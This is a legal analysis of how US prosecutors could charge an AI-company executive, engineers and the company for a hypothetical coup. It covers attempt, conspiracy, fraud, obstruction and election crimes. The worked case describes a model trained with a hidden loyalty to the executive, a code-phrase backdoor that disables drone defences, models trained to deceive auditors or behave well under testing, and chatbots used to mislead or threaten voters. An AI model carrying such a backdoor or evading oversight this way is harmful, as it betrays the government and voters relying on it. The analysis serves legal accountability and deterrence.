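If prosecutors cannot charge conspiracy, attempt is the main charge available when the police stop the executive before the attack. Federal law punishes an attempt only if the statute for that particular offence covers it, and the statutes on treason, insurrection and seditious conspiracy do not. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2025), Congress has covered attempts at nearly all of the most common federal offences. These include killing a federal officer, damaging federal property and hacking, so prosecutors could charge the executive with attempting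 parts of the coup but not the coup itself.

Attempt requires intent to commit the underlying crime, even if the completed crime requires less. An executive who is reckless about the guards' lives may therefore be guilty of murder if one of them dies, but is not guilty of attempted murder if they all survive.

Courts differ on how close to the crime a substantial step must come. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.4 Attempt*, the step must show unequivocally that the crime will happen unless something independent interrupts it. Another appeals court, reviewing several cases in 2023, noted that the defendants had all finished planning and that most were within a day of acting. Other courts have found attempts even where major steps remained. According to the Congressional Research Service, these cases show the influence of the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in that the greater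 the harm, the further from completion a court will find a substantial step. That would help prosecutors in the worked case, because few harms are greater than the violent overthrow of a government.

Giving a model a hidden loyalty would probably, by itself, be what courts call preparation rather than a substantial step. A general disposition to favour the executive could serve many aims, including spying on competitors, and it does not show that a particular crime is about to happen.

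A more specific loyalty could count as a substantial step towards a crime. Suppose the executive trains the model that runs the Capitol's drone defences to shut them down on hearing a code phrase, and the model is now in service. Under the Model Penal Code, a model statute that has shaped much American criminal law, gathering the implements needed for a crime can be a substantial step. Connecticut's statute also lists possessing materials specially designed for the crime and asking an innocent agent to carry out part of it. Neither binds a federal court, but both support treating the installed model as a substantial step towards destroying the building, particularly if armed drones are ready. If the drones do not exist yet, the defence would have the better argument.

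Using autonomous systems could make a person guilty of attempt earlier. Someone who sets the timer on a bomb has committed attempt even if the explosion is hours away, because they have nothing left to do. If the executive gives AI agents a target, a budget and an order to attack in six months without further instructions, the executive has also taken their last step. The Model Penal Code covers a person who believes that a result will follow without further conduct on their part. A federal court might still hesitate if the agents had yet to buy drones or find a launch site, because so much could go wrong before the attack. No court has decided how to measure how close a defendant is to completing a crime when machines will carry out the remaining steps.

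Once the executive's acts amount to an attempt, neither a change of mind nor failure for reasons unknown to the executive undoes the crime. An executive who spoke the code phrase and launched the drones would still be guilty of attempt if security staff had already replaced the compromised model with a clean copy. At this stage, prosecutors could use Section 2(b) only in combination with an attempt charge, because by itself it requires a completed offence.

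### The company

A company can commit a federal crime through its staff. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held a railway criminally liable for illegal rebates that an employee paid to a customer. Prosecutors must prove that the employee acted within the scope of the job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company.

The executive's lawyers and the company's lawyers might disagree about whether the executive was acting within the job and whether the executive meant to benefit the company. Running AI systems is plainly part of an AI executive's job, and courts have often convicted companies of acts that their own policies forbade. But an executive who used the company's computers purely to become ruler, and intended to abandon the company afterwards, was not acting for its benefit. To show an intent to benefit the company, prosecutors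 would look for messages about government contracts or about stopping a plan to break it up.

In the first version of the worked case, the company could be guilty of conspiracy along with the three insiders. In *Stevens*, the Eleventh Circuit reaffirmed that colleagues cannot escape a conspiracy charge by claiming that they and the company are one legal person. In the second version, the company cannot count as the second conspirator the executive lacks. Stevens owned his companies outright, but the court also quoted another appeals court's remark that an officer acting alone for a corporation could not conspire with it.

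It is less clear whether an AI agent's conduct can make a company guilty when no employee did anything wrong. Just Security expects prosecutors will increasingly try to extend *New York Central* from employees to AI agents. Its closest example is a 2024 civil case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. A criminal court would also have to find a guilty mind. Krook suggests borrowing an Australian approach that infers a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. Under that approach, a court could find an AI company with no safety testing reckless even if no single manager was.

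A court cannot imprison a company. The usual maximum fine for a felony is $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. Such a fine might be trivial for a large AI company unless the attack did great damage.

### Engineers who help

An engineer who joins the plan is a conspirator, and the executive is then no longer acting alone. An engineer can also be guilty without any agreement, by aiding and abetting under § 2(a). As the Congressional Research Service explains, the engineer must do something to help, intend the crime to succeed and know about it in advance. Someone must commit the crime, but a court need not have convicted that person. The help can be small and need not relate to every element of the crime. The engineer faces the same punishment as the main offender.

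In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must learn of the plan while it is still possible to walk away. An engineer who learns of the drone attack hours beforehand and still keeps the drones' control servers online is therefore guilty of aiding it. An engineer who learns of it only afterwards is not, but becomes an accessory after the fact by deleting the logs to protect the executive. An accessory faces at most half the main offender's maximum sentence, or 15 years if the main offender faces life in prison or death.

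Knowledge without active participation is harder to judge. *Rosemond* treats people who actively take part in a crime with full knowledge of it as intending it, but the Court left open the case of a gun seller who knows what a customer plans and does not care. Just Security contrasts the prosecutions of Backpage, a classified advertising site, and FedEx, the delivery company. Backpage staff had rewritten prostitution advertisements to hide what they were selling. Two executives pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more on at least some charges. FedEx had carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

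By that comparison, an engineer who builds a feature that only the plot needs, such as a way to hide the model's loyalty from government auditors, is at serious risk of criminal liability once the engineer knows what it is for. One who has heard rumours and keeps maintaining the company's ordinary chatbot probably is not. A senior Justice Department official said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about digital currencies, but added that the law is technology neutral.

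Prosecutors have another option for engineers who know about the attack but do not care whether it succeeds. 18 U.S.C. § 2339A makes it a crime to provide services, equipment or expert help knowing that someone will use them to prepare or carry out any of a list of violent offences, including killing federal officers and destroying federal property. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the engineer wanted the attack to succeed or that it took place. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or life if someone dies.

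An engineer who honestly believes the hidden loyalty is a security test has committed none of these crimes and would be an innocent agent, like the drivers with the sealed containers. That defence weakens if the engineer notices that the "test" is running in a live government system, suspects the truth and deliberately stops reading the reports.

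## What can be charged if the plan relies on deceit?

If the insiders rely on forged records and a disloyal model and never agree to use drones, federal prosecutors would turn to the statutes on conspiracy to defraud the United States and obstruction of an official proceeding. They used both in *United States v. Trump*, the closest an American prosecution has come to charging someone with keeping national power by deceit.

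### Fraud without a loss of money

The general conspiracy statute, 18 U.S.C. § 371, covers agreements to defraud the United States or any of its agencies, as well as agreements to commit other federal crimes. The maximum sentence is five years.

Fraud usually means cheating someone out of money or property, but the Supreme Court has long read the word more broadly in this statute. In *Haas v. Henkel* (1910), a case about speculators accused of getting cotton crop figures from a government statistician before publication, it held that the government need not lose any money. In *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), it said that the crime includes obstructing a lawful government function "by deceit, craft or trickery, or at least by means that are dishonest", so force is not necessary.

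The defendants in *Hammerschmidt* had handed out leaflets urging men to refuse to register for the draft in the First World War. The Court ruled for them, holding that open defiance of a law is not fraud. The insiders in the worked case could not use that argument, because a hidden loyalty works only while officials don't know about it.

Courts have set other limits, which Smith lists in his final report on the Trump prosecution. The conspirators must target a specific function of the federal government. Deceiving a state government or a private company is not enough, even if it receives federal money. Obstructing the federal function must also be a purpose of the conspiracy, not just a result the conspirators foresee. For example, a financial crime that leaves the tax authorities with false figures is not automatically a conspiracy to defraud them. Finally, prosecutors must prove that the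 defendant knew a statement was false or deliberately disregarded whether it was true.

The biggest legal risk for prosecutors is that the Supreme Court may narrow § 371, as it has other fraud laws. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), it overturned the convictions of officials who had closed lanes on a bridge to punish a New Jersey mayor, because they were not trying to obtain money or property. Smith concluded that the Court had no good basis for imposing the same limit on § 371. The broad reading is more than a century old, and Congress re-enacted the statute in 1948 knowing how courts understood it. The Court also declined to hear three challenges to this part of the statute between 2013 and 2021. His arguments are strong, but he was a prosecutor defending his own charge, and a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent.

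### Obstruction after *Fischer*

Congress passed 18 U.S.C. § 1512(c) in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. Its first paragraph makes it a crime to corruptly alter, destroy or conceal a record to keep it out of an official proceeding. The second, § 1512(c)(2), applies to anyone who "otherwise" obstructs such a proceeding. The maximum sentence is 20 years, and § 1512(k) sets the same maximum for conspiracy. Official proceedings include those before Congress, and judges in Washington have agreed that the electoral vote count is one of them.

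After January 6, 2021, prosecutors used the second paragraph against people who had entered the Capitol, in at least 355 cases according to Pompilio's *Supreme Court Rules in Fischer v. U.S* (2024). One defendant, a police officer named Joseph Fischer, argued that the paragraph had to be read together with the first and so concerned evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States*, the appeals court in Washington disagreed and held that the paragraph covers every form of obstruction, including violence.

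In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Fischer v United States* that to convict someone of obstructing an official proceeding under 18 U.S.C. § 1512(c)(2), prosecutors must prove that the defendant impaired, or tried to impair, the availability or integrity of records, documents, objects or other things used in the proceeding. Breaking into the building where the proceeding is held is no longer enough by itself.

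The crime still covers the use of false documents. The Court said that it includes "creating false evidence" and cited *United States v. Reich* (2007), in which a man forged a court order and sent it to his opponent, hoping the opponent would withdraw a petition.

The statute should therefore still cover the falsified election records in step 4 of the worked case if the insiders wanted Congress to rely on them. The simplest example is an electronic certificate that names the wrong presidential electors and carries a governor's forged signature. The defence might argue that Congress counts paper certificates, so a computer file is not a thing used in the proceeding. That argument would probably fail, because the statute also covers attempts, and making a file to pass for the real certificate is an attempt to corrupt the count. The defence would have a stronger argument if the insiders had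 altered only a copy on a public website that nobody in Congress consults.

The charge is harder to bring when the falsified records are further from Congress. Insiders who change vote totals in a county database interfere with a state's tally, which is not an official proceeding because the statutory definition covers only federal ones. But if the governor believes the altered totals and signs a certificate for the losing candidate's electors, the certificate has false contents despite its genuine signature, and the insiders have used the governor as an innocent agent to put false evidence before Congress's count. A court could well accept that theory if prosecutors proved that the insiders had Congress's count in mind when they changed the totals, but no court has yet ruled on it.

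*Fischer* also limits how prosecutors can charge a drone attack. Section 1512(c)(2) no longer covers an attack that merely interrupts the count, but it does cover one meant to burn the certificates, and probably one meant to frighten Congress into accepting forged certificates.

One person acting alone can violate § 1512(c)(2), so prosecutors could charge the lone executive in the second version of the worked case. They still could not use § 371 or § 1512(k), which require at least two people.

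### How prosecutors charged Trump

A federal grand jury indicted Donald Trump on August 1, 2023 on four counts: conspiracy to defraud the United States, obstruction of an official proceeding, conspiracy to obstruct that proceeding, and conspiracy against citizens' right to vote. The alleged fraud targeted a government function, the selection and certification of the president. According to the indictment, Trump and six unnamed co-conspirators spread claims of election fraud they knew to be false, pressed state officials to change results, and organised false slates of electors in seven states he had lost.

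Smith preferred these well-tested statutes to an insurrection charge, but he also prepared for the law to change. Before seeking the indictment, his office checked that the false certificates would let it prove obstruction even under a narrow reading of § 1512. Jurecic and Parloff (2025), in *Notes on the Smith Report, Vol. 1*, point out that *Fischer* defeated most of the obstruction charges against the rioters. Smith's obstruction charge against Trump survived the ruling, at least in theory.

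He expected the main dispute at trial to be whether Trump had used deceit. Some of his evidence came from people who had told Trump that particular claims were false, including Georgia's secretary of state and Trump's running mate. The claims also kept changing. In Arizona, the alleged number of non-citizen voters began at 36,000, rose to a few hundred thousand, fell to 32,000 and then returned to 36,000. Prosecutors in the worked case would have less need to infer from such a pattern that the defendant knew the truth, because an engineer who wrote the training instructions for a hidden loyalty could not easily claim to have believed that the model was loyal to its users.

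### Three defences

Smith expected Trump to say that he sincerely believed he had won. He answered that a sincere grievance does not excuse lying to the government. He relied on *Dennis v. United States* (1966), in which union officials were accused of falsely swearing that they were not Communists so that their union could use a federal labour board. The officials could not defend themselves by arguing that the law requiring the oath was unconstitutional. Likewise, an executive's belief that AI would govern better than Congress would not excuse lying to government officials, even if it explained the lies.

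The indictment conceded that Trump had a right to talk about the election and even to claim falsely that he had won. Prosecutors charged him with using specific, checkable falsehoods to obstruct the count. The trial judge accepted this distinction and refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. Company insiders would have an even weaker free-speech defence, because a false test report sent privately to a government department contributes nothing to public debate.

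A defendant may also argue that they lacked criminal intent because they relied on a lawyer's advice. In Washington's federal courts, the defendant must have told the lawyer all the material facts and then followed the advice in good faith, and the defence fails if the lawyer was part of the crime. Smith thought that Trump's lawyers were accomplices. Just Security's *3 Highlights in Special Counsel Jack Smith's Final Report* identifies another weakness in this defence. On January 4, 2021, the lawyer John Eastman described two ways for the vice president to interfere with the electoral count and admitted that both would break federal law. Eastman favoured the less aggressive one, but Trump preferred the other.

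An AI executive who claimed to have relied on a company lawyer's advice would have trouble meeting the requirement of full disclosure to the lawyer. The lawyer's approval of "custom behaviour settings" for a government model would protect no one if the lawyer had not been told that the settings made the model obey the executive. If the executive did explain everything and the lawyer then helped to hide it, the lawyer could be charged alongside the executive.

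### Immunity, and a case without a verdict

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity for the use of core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and no immunity for unofficial acts. Smith went to a new grand jury, which approved the same four charges based on conduct he considered unprotected. The new indictment left out, for example, Trump's attempts to use the Justice Department to support his claims.

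Trump won the 2024 election before any trial. On November 25, Smith asked the court to dismiss the case because the Justice Department holds that the Constitution forbids prosecuting a sitting president. He maintained that the evidence was sufficient to convict, but no jury heard it and no appeals court decided whether the charges fitted the facts. The case is a good guide to how careful prosecutors would frame a charge of taking power by deceit, but it is weak evidence that they would win.

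The co-conspirators resemble the insiders in the worked case more closely than Trump does. Most were private lawyers, and they had no immunity of their own. Smith had preliminarily concluded that he could justify charging some of them, but the election ended that work too. Trump later pardoned people involved in the false-elector scheme for any federal crimes.

An executive therefore has no immunity, whether or not the president is part of the plot, but one who plots with the president might benefit indirectly from the president's immunity. The Supreme Court said that prosecutors may not use a president's immune acts as evidence against that president, even to prove a crime that immunity does not cover. No court appears to have settled whether the same rule applies at an accomplice's trial. If it does, prosecutors might be unable to tell the jury that the president had ordered a department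 to install the disloyal model.

### The state cases over false electors

Five states brought charges over the false slates.

| State | Accused | Main charges | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 16 electors | Forgery, conspiracy | Dismissed in 2025 |
| Georgia | Trump and 18 others | Racketeering, forgery, false statements, computer crimes | Dismissed in 2025 |
| Arizona | 11 electors, 5 lawyers, 2 aides | Conspiracy, fraud, forgery | Dropped in June 2026; attorney general seeking a new indictment |
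| Nevada | 6 electors | Forgery, offering a false document for filing | Dismissed in August 2026; state planning an appeal |
| Wisconsin | 2 lawyers, 1 campaign official | 11 counts of forgery | Awaiting trial at last report |

The Georgia case was the most ambitious. The state's racketeering law lets a prosecutor treat a group of people as a criminal enterprise and combine their separate crimes into one charge, which carries five to 20 years in prison. The 2023 indictment did this with the false certificates, pressure on officials, false statements, and the copying of voting software and data in a rural county. A prosecutor could likewise charge steps 2, 3 and 4 of the worked case in a single count.

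Four defendants pleaded guilty within months and avoided prison. The case against the others ended for reasons largely unrelated to the racketeering theory. An appeals court removed the district attorney, Fani Willis, because of her relationship with a lawyer she had hired to run the prosecution. Her replacement dropped the case in November 2025, reasoning that it belonged in federal court and that Georgia could not realistically try a sitting president.

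The Nevada judge did address the substance. The six electors had signed their certificate at a ceremony outside the legislature, which they broadcast online and called political theatre. ABC News' *Judge drops Nevada case against electors accused of forging certificate* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that this openness weighed against an intent to defraud. She also found that prosecutors had kept evidence favorable to the electors from the grand jury. A Michigan judge had likewise found too little evidence that the electors there meant to deceive anyone. Both rulings follow *Hammerschmidt*'s distinction between defiance and fraud, and neither would help insiders who forged records in secret.

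Arizona's case failed over procedure. A judge sent it back because prosecutors had not shown the grand jury relevant parts of the federal law on certifying presidential elections, which the defence said had allowed competing slates. Future plotters could not use that argument. Congress amended the law in 2022 to allow each state only one slate and make the governor responsible for it, according to ABC News' *Arizona prosecutors dismissing fake elector case but vow to seek new indictment* (2026).

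The state attorney general, Kris Mayes, lost an appeal and dropped the charges in June 2026, a day before a deadline for starting again with a new grand jury. Riley (2026) reports in *Arizona's 'fake electors' seek to block future prosecution* that former defendants have asked an appeals court to stop her from bringing any new case. Her reelection in November (Schutsky, 2026, *Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes wins reelection, Associated Press calls race*) keeps a new indictment possible, because her Republican challengers had promised to end the prosecution.

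The Wisconsin prosecutors charged the lawyers Jim Troupis and Kenneth Chesebro and the campaign official Mike Roman, but none of the electors. They accuse the three men of tricking the electors into signing. Most of the ten electors told investigators that they had not expected anyone to send their signatures to Congress unless a court ruled for Trump. Each forgery count carries up to six years in prison. The three men pleaded not guilty in June 2026 and say that they were only keeping Trump's options open.

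This matches Smith's view that Trump's lawyers had duped many of the electors. Just Security notes that his view is hard to reconcile with the charges other states brought against electors. In the worked case, prosecutors should follow Wisconsin's approach. A county official who signs false totals because an AI system supplied them is a witness, and charging that official would only help the insiders spread the blame.

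### Why a pardon does not end a state case

The Constitution limits pardons to "Offences against the United States", so Trump's pardons did not end the state prosecutions. According to ABC News' *Former Trump attorneys, aides plead not guilty* (2026), Troupis and Roman nevertheless argue that casting electoral votes is a federal process, so Wisconsin cannot prosecute them for it and their pardons eliminate one of the 11 counts.

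The argument has some support. In 2024 the Georgia judge threw out three counts about false papers filed with a federal court, because policing such filings is a federal matter. But the Supreme Court held in *In re Green* (1890) that a state may punish illegal voting for presidential electors. The Court has also said that electors perform a federal function without being federal officers. The Wisconsin argument will probably fail, and even if it succeeds, it would affect only one count.

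State prosecutors in the worked case could avoid most of this dispute by charging the insiders with falsifying the state's own records, such as county totals and the voter database. A presidential pardon would not cover those charges, whatever happens in Wisconsin.

### A government deceived by its AI supplier

The hidden loyalty in step 1 is much more likely to lead to a conviction once the insiders sell the model to the federal government and lie about what it will do.

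Suppose the company supplies a model to help the Defense Department plan the protection of Washington. The company promises in the contract that the model will follow only the department's instructions. The executive and the engineers know that it will obey the executive first, and they have agreed to hide this so that they can control the department's decisions. This is a strong case under § 371 because they have agreed to obstruct a specific federal function by deceit, and delivering the model is an overt act. The crime is complete at that point, even if someone discovers the hidden loyalty a week later and the executive never uses it.

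The case is weaker if the company made no promise and nobody asked. Silence is generally fraud only when someone has a duty to speak, so a department that wants this protection should write the duty into its contracts. Prosecutors would still have a good argument if the engineers had trained the model to lie to auditors or to behave well whenever it detected a test, because that is active concealment and the engineers would have caused the model's false answers.

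Purpose could also be in dispute. A company might secretly train a model to recommend its own products to every customer. If one of those customers is a federal agency, the damage to the agency's decisions may be only a foreseeable side effect, which is not enough for § 371. A sales manager who signs the assurance of loyalty without checking it is probably not guilty under § 371 either. Deliberate disregard for the truth can count as knowing falsehood, but the manager never agreed to obstruct anything.

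Governments often buy AI through other companies, so *Tanner v. United States* (1987) is relevant. The defendants had allegedly cheated a private electricity cooperative that depended on a federal loan guarantee. The Supreme Court held that deceiving the cooperative was not a fraud on the United States, but that using it to pass false information to a federal agency would be. So if the insiders sell their model to a drone manufacturer, prosecutors would have to prove that the insiders meant to use the manufacturer to deceive the armed forces. Section 371 would not cover lies to a state election office, which would mostly be a matter for state law.

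The insiders could be committing a fraud on the United States if they keep their best model for themselves and tell federal testers that it does not exist, with the purpose of defeating the testing. The obstruction statute would rarely apply, since routine purchasing and testing are probably not official proceedings. It would apply if the company gave forged test logs to a congressional inquiry.

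Prosecutors could charge a lone executive with making a false statement to a federal agency, a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001 with a usual maximum of five years in prison. The more serious charge is wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property and carries up to 20 years. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor had won public work by lying about its use of a disadvantaged supplier. The Supreme Court held that winning a contract through a material lie can be fraud even if the defendant did not intend the customer to lose money. An executive who sold a secretly disloyal model to the Pentagon therefore could not escape the charge by proving that the model was worth the price. The charge might fail if the executive gave the model away, because the Pentagon would have paid nothing for it.

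## Which election laws would apply?

The fourth charge in the Trump indictment, conspiracy against the right to vote, comes from a group of laws that protect voters. In step 3 of the worked case, the insiders deceive voters, which a company with a popular chatbot could do in millions of private conversations at once. Whether this is a federal crime depends on what the chatbot does to the voter.

| Interference | Main federal statutes | Maximum prison term | Can one person commit it? |
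|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading voters | None, apart from campaign-finance rules | 5 years for a deliberate breach of those rules | Yes |
| Deceiving voters about how or when to vote | 18 U.S.C. § 241, though its reach is unsettled | 10 years | No |
| Intimidating voters | 18 U.S.C. § 594; 52 U.S.C. § 20511(1); § 241 | 1 year; 5 years; 10 years | Yes, except § 241 |
| Altering votes or voter rolls | 52 U.S.C. § 20511(2); § 241; 18 U.S.C. § 1030 | 5 years; 10 years; up to 20 years | Yes, except § 241 |

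### Persuasion

Persuading someone to vote for a candidate is not a crime, however effective the persuasion. The First Amendment protects political argument more strongly than almost any other speech. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that companies may spend without limit on it, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) it refused to treat a statement as unprotected merely because it is false. An executive may therefore use the company's chatbot to argue for a candidate. If the chatbot's messages include lies about a rival's record, the rival can sue for defamation, but federal prosecutors would have no obvious charge. The defence could rely on the executive's free-speech rights rather than the chatbot's, because an executive who chooses the message is using the chatbot much as a publisher uses a printing press.

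Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than world championship debaters and more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. The experiments did not measure votes, but insiders who kept a stronger model for themselves might swing a close election by persuasion alone, without breaking any election law.

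Under 52 U.S.C. § 10307(c), anyone who offers to pay people for voting when a federal candidate is on the ballot faces up to five years in prison. According to the Department of Justice's 2017 manual for election prosecutors, the payment can be anything with monetary value, and courts have counted food stamps. A free month of the chatbot for every user who votes would probably qualify, even if the company did not care whom they voted for.

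The manual is still a useful guide to these statutes, but its policy advice, which favours federal restraint in election investigations, may not last. *Yet Another Sign that the Trump Administration is Laying the Groundwork*, a legal commentary, describes the manual's status as uncertain.

### Campaign money

Campaign-finance law bars corporations from contributing money or services to candidates for federal office. A company that lends a candidate its best model for free, or plans its chatbot's messages with the candidate's staff, has probably made an illegal contribution. The company may sell the candidate the same model at the normal price. It may also spend without limit on its own campaign for the candidate, as long as it does not coordinate with the candidate. It would have to report spending on messages that expressly tell people how to vote, but a chatbot can slant its answers without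 doing that.

Foreign nationals, other than permanent residents, may not spend money to influence any American election. The three insiders are citizens, so this ban would matter only if a foreign national took part, such as an investor who paid for the campaign or a colleague who helped decide how to spend the money.

To convict someone of breaking these rules, prosecutors must prove that the violation was knowing and willful. According to *Election Law Violations*, a survey of the field, the Federal Election Commission can impose civil fines, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. The five-year maximum prison sentence applies when the sums involved reach $25,000 in a year.

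Insiders who hide their spending from the commission might also be conspiring to defraud the United States under § 371. Prosecutors used that theory in 2018 against Russians accused of running a covert social media campaign during the 2016 election. A judge let the charge against one of the Russian companies go ahead, but the Justice Department dropped the case against it before trial.

### False voting instructions and the Mackey case

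Lies about how to vote have much less constitutional protection than lies about candidates. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court remarked that it did not doubt that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The Department of Justice's *Voter Intimidation Under Federal Law* (2024) says it is illegal to spread lies about when, where or how to vote in order to keep others from casting a proper ballot, but it does not name the statute that makes this illegal.

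The main candidate is 18 U.S.C. § 241, *Conspiracy against rights*, which applies to two or more people who conspire to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" anyone in the exercise of a federal right, including voting for federal offices. The plan need not succeed, and most courts do not require an overt act. Congress passed the original version in 1870 in response to white supremacist violence in the South, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site.

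Days before the 2016 presidential election, Douglass Mackey, who had about 51,000 Twitter followers, posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. About 5,000 people texted the number shown. Nearly all received an automatic reply saying that the ad did not come from the Clinton campaign, and prosecutors offered no evidence that Mackey's posts had kept anyone from voting. A jury convicted him under § 241 in 2023, after twice reporting that it could not agree, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

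In July 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the conviction in *United States v. Mackey* and ordered an acquittal. The judges explained that posting the images alone was not a crime under § 241, even if Mackey had meant to stop people voting, because the statute punishes only conspiracies. Prosecutors had to prove that he had knowingly agreed with others. Members of a private Twitter group called the War Room had discussed similar images, and one of them pleaded guilty and testified. But that witness had never met or spoken to Mackey, who had posted nothing in the group for two weeks. The group received more than 600 messages a day, only 12 in total concerned the plan, and nobody could show that Mackey had read any of those 12. He said he had found the images on a public message board, where similar ones were already circulating.

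The court did not require an explicit promise. If an online group plans a terrorist attack and a member who said nothing then helps carry it out, a jury may infer that the member had joined the plot. Similarly, an engineer who never answers the executive's message but then trains the chatbot to give out the wrong election date could be part of the conspiracy. The inference would be stronger than it was against Mackey, because an engineer could not find the training data by chance on a public message board.

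The judges assumed that § 241 covers lies about voting but did not decide the point, and no appeals court has settled it. The Supreme Court has applied the statute to stuffing ballot boxes, which involves no threat to anybody. In 2005 a trial judge held that it covered a scheme to jam the phone lines of services offering voters rides to the polls, although the jury convicted the defendant only of telephone harassment. The defence would reply that "injure" appears beside "oppress, threaten, or intimidate" and does not give fair warning that a false post is a ten-year felony. Prosecutors probably have the better argument, since misdirecting a voter can deprive that person of a vote as surely as destroying the ballot.

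### The fake Biden calls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a robocall that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice. Prosecutors said the call suggested that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls.

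New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate, which carries up to a year in jail (Fortune, 2024). Kramer argued that the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, so it was only a straw poll and the suppression law did not apply. He also argued that Biden was not a candidate because he was not on the ballot. The jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025 (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Neither argument would help insiders who sent similar robocalls before an ordinary general election in the voice of a candidate on the ballot.

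Regulators had more success. In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans misleading caller information. The phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). The FCC also confirmed in February 2024 that existing limits on robocalls apply to cloned voices. These rules cover telephone calls, so insiders who put the same lie in a chatbot's answers would not break them.

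### Threats to voters

Section 594 makes it a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in prison, to intimidate, threaten or coerce someone in order to interfere with their vote in a federal general election. The Department of Justice reads it as requiring an intent to make voters act against their will through fear of losing something of value, such as money, a job, liberty or safety.

*Criminal penalties*, 52 U.S.C. § 20511(1), sets a maximum of five years in prison for much the same conduct. It also protects people who are registering to vote or helping others vote. One person acting alone can violate either section. When two or more people agree on the intimidation, it can also fall under § 241, which has a ten-year maximum.

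An AI company could frighten people in ways that few other employers or landlords could, because many users tell chatbots about their health, debts or immigration status. If the executive has the chatbot warn selected users that it will publish their conversations if they vote, the threat fits both § 594 and § 20511(1), because users would fear losing their privacy and some would fear losing their liberty. A chatbot's prediction of disaster if the other party wins is only argument, even if the language is alarming.

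The manual warns that voter intimidation is hard to prosecute because it is usually subtle and witnessed only by the victims, who must testify in public against the person who frightened them. Chatbot threats would leave better evidence. The company's servers might hold the exact words sent to each voter, and the executive's instructions might show why the system targeted those voters. Prosecutors would still want some victims to testify about what they feared.

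A message can contain both a lie and a threat. In 1992 the North Carolina Republican Party accepted a court order after thousands of minority voters received postcards containing false voting information and a threat of prosecution. That was a civil case, but a similar message from an AI system could support an intimidation charge even if a court decided that § 241 does not cover lies.

### Changing votes and voter rolls

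Section 20511(2) punishes anyone who defrauds a state's residents of a fair federal election by submitting registrations, or by obtaining, casting or tabulating ballots, that they know to be materially false. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Using an AI system to register invented voters and request postal ballots for them would easily fall under this section. It would also fall under § 10307(c), which covers false names and addresses in registrations. One appeals court has held that each forged name on a ballot document is a separate offence under § 10307(c), so a system that forged ten thousand names could expose the executive to ten thousand counts.

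Section 20511(2) is harder to apply if the insiders change only the totals and not the ballots. It concerns false ballots, and the defence could argue that it doesn't cover a false count of genuine ones. Section 241 avoids that problem if there are at least two conspirators. Courts have long applied it to officials who altered the count, and federal prosecutors in Kentucky used it against people who changed votes at voting machines.

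Changing totals by computer may also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030, which protects certain computers against unauthorised access and damage. It was once unclear whether these included voting machines that never connect to the internet. Since the *Defending the Integrity of Voting Systems Act* (2020), the law has covered any computer that is part of a voting system if officials use it in a federal election or if it has moved in or affected interstate commerce (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A first offence usually carries ten years or less. The 20-year maximum reported in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs law that makes hacking election systems a federal crime* applies only to some repeat or aggravated offences.

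A state's voter registration database may not count as part of a "voting system", because that term mainly refers to equipment for preparing ballots and counting votes. This makes little practical difference, since the Act already covered computers connected to the internet.

The Congressional Research Service's *Voting Systems and Federal Law* lists the 2021 prosecution of two Iranian nationals among recent uses of § 1030. The indictment alleged that they took data on more than 100,000 voters from a state election website and helped send voters threatening emails in the name of the Proud Boys. Neither man appears to have stood trial. The insiders could likewise face both hacking and intimidation charges if they used stolen voter records to choose whom to threaten.

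A lone executive might also manipulate a county clerk's AI assistant into marking thousands of eligible voters as dead, so that the clerk removes them from the roll. Section 242 makes it a crime to willfully deprive others of their rights "under color of law", meaning with state authority. Prosecutors could argue that the executive used the clerk as an innocent agent. No court has decided such a case, and the offence usually carries only one year in prison.

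### Laws on election deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a person. Congress has set no standard for deepfakes in campaigns. About 31 states regulate them, and at least 28 require a label on AI-generated content, according to Walker's *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (2026). Judges have blocked several of the broader laws.

California lost two laws on deceptive election content in court in August 2025. One required large platforms to remove certain deepfakes of candidates when users reported them. The other banned "materially deceptive" election content and allowed anyone who received it to sue. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge held that the second law violated the First Amendment. AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* summarises the judge's view that the rise of AI does not justify departing from established free-speech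 principles. California has appealed, and HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page from the challengers' lawyers, shows that the parties were still arguing over the platform law in March 2026.

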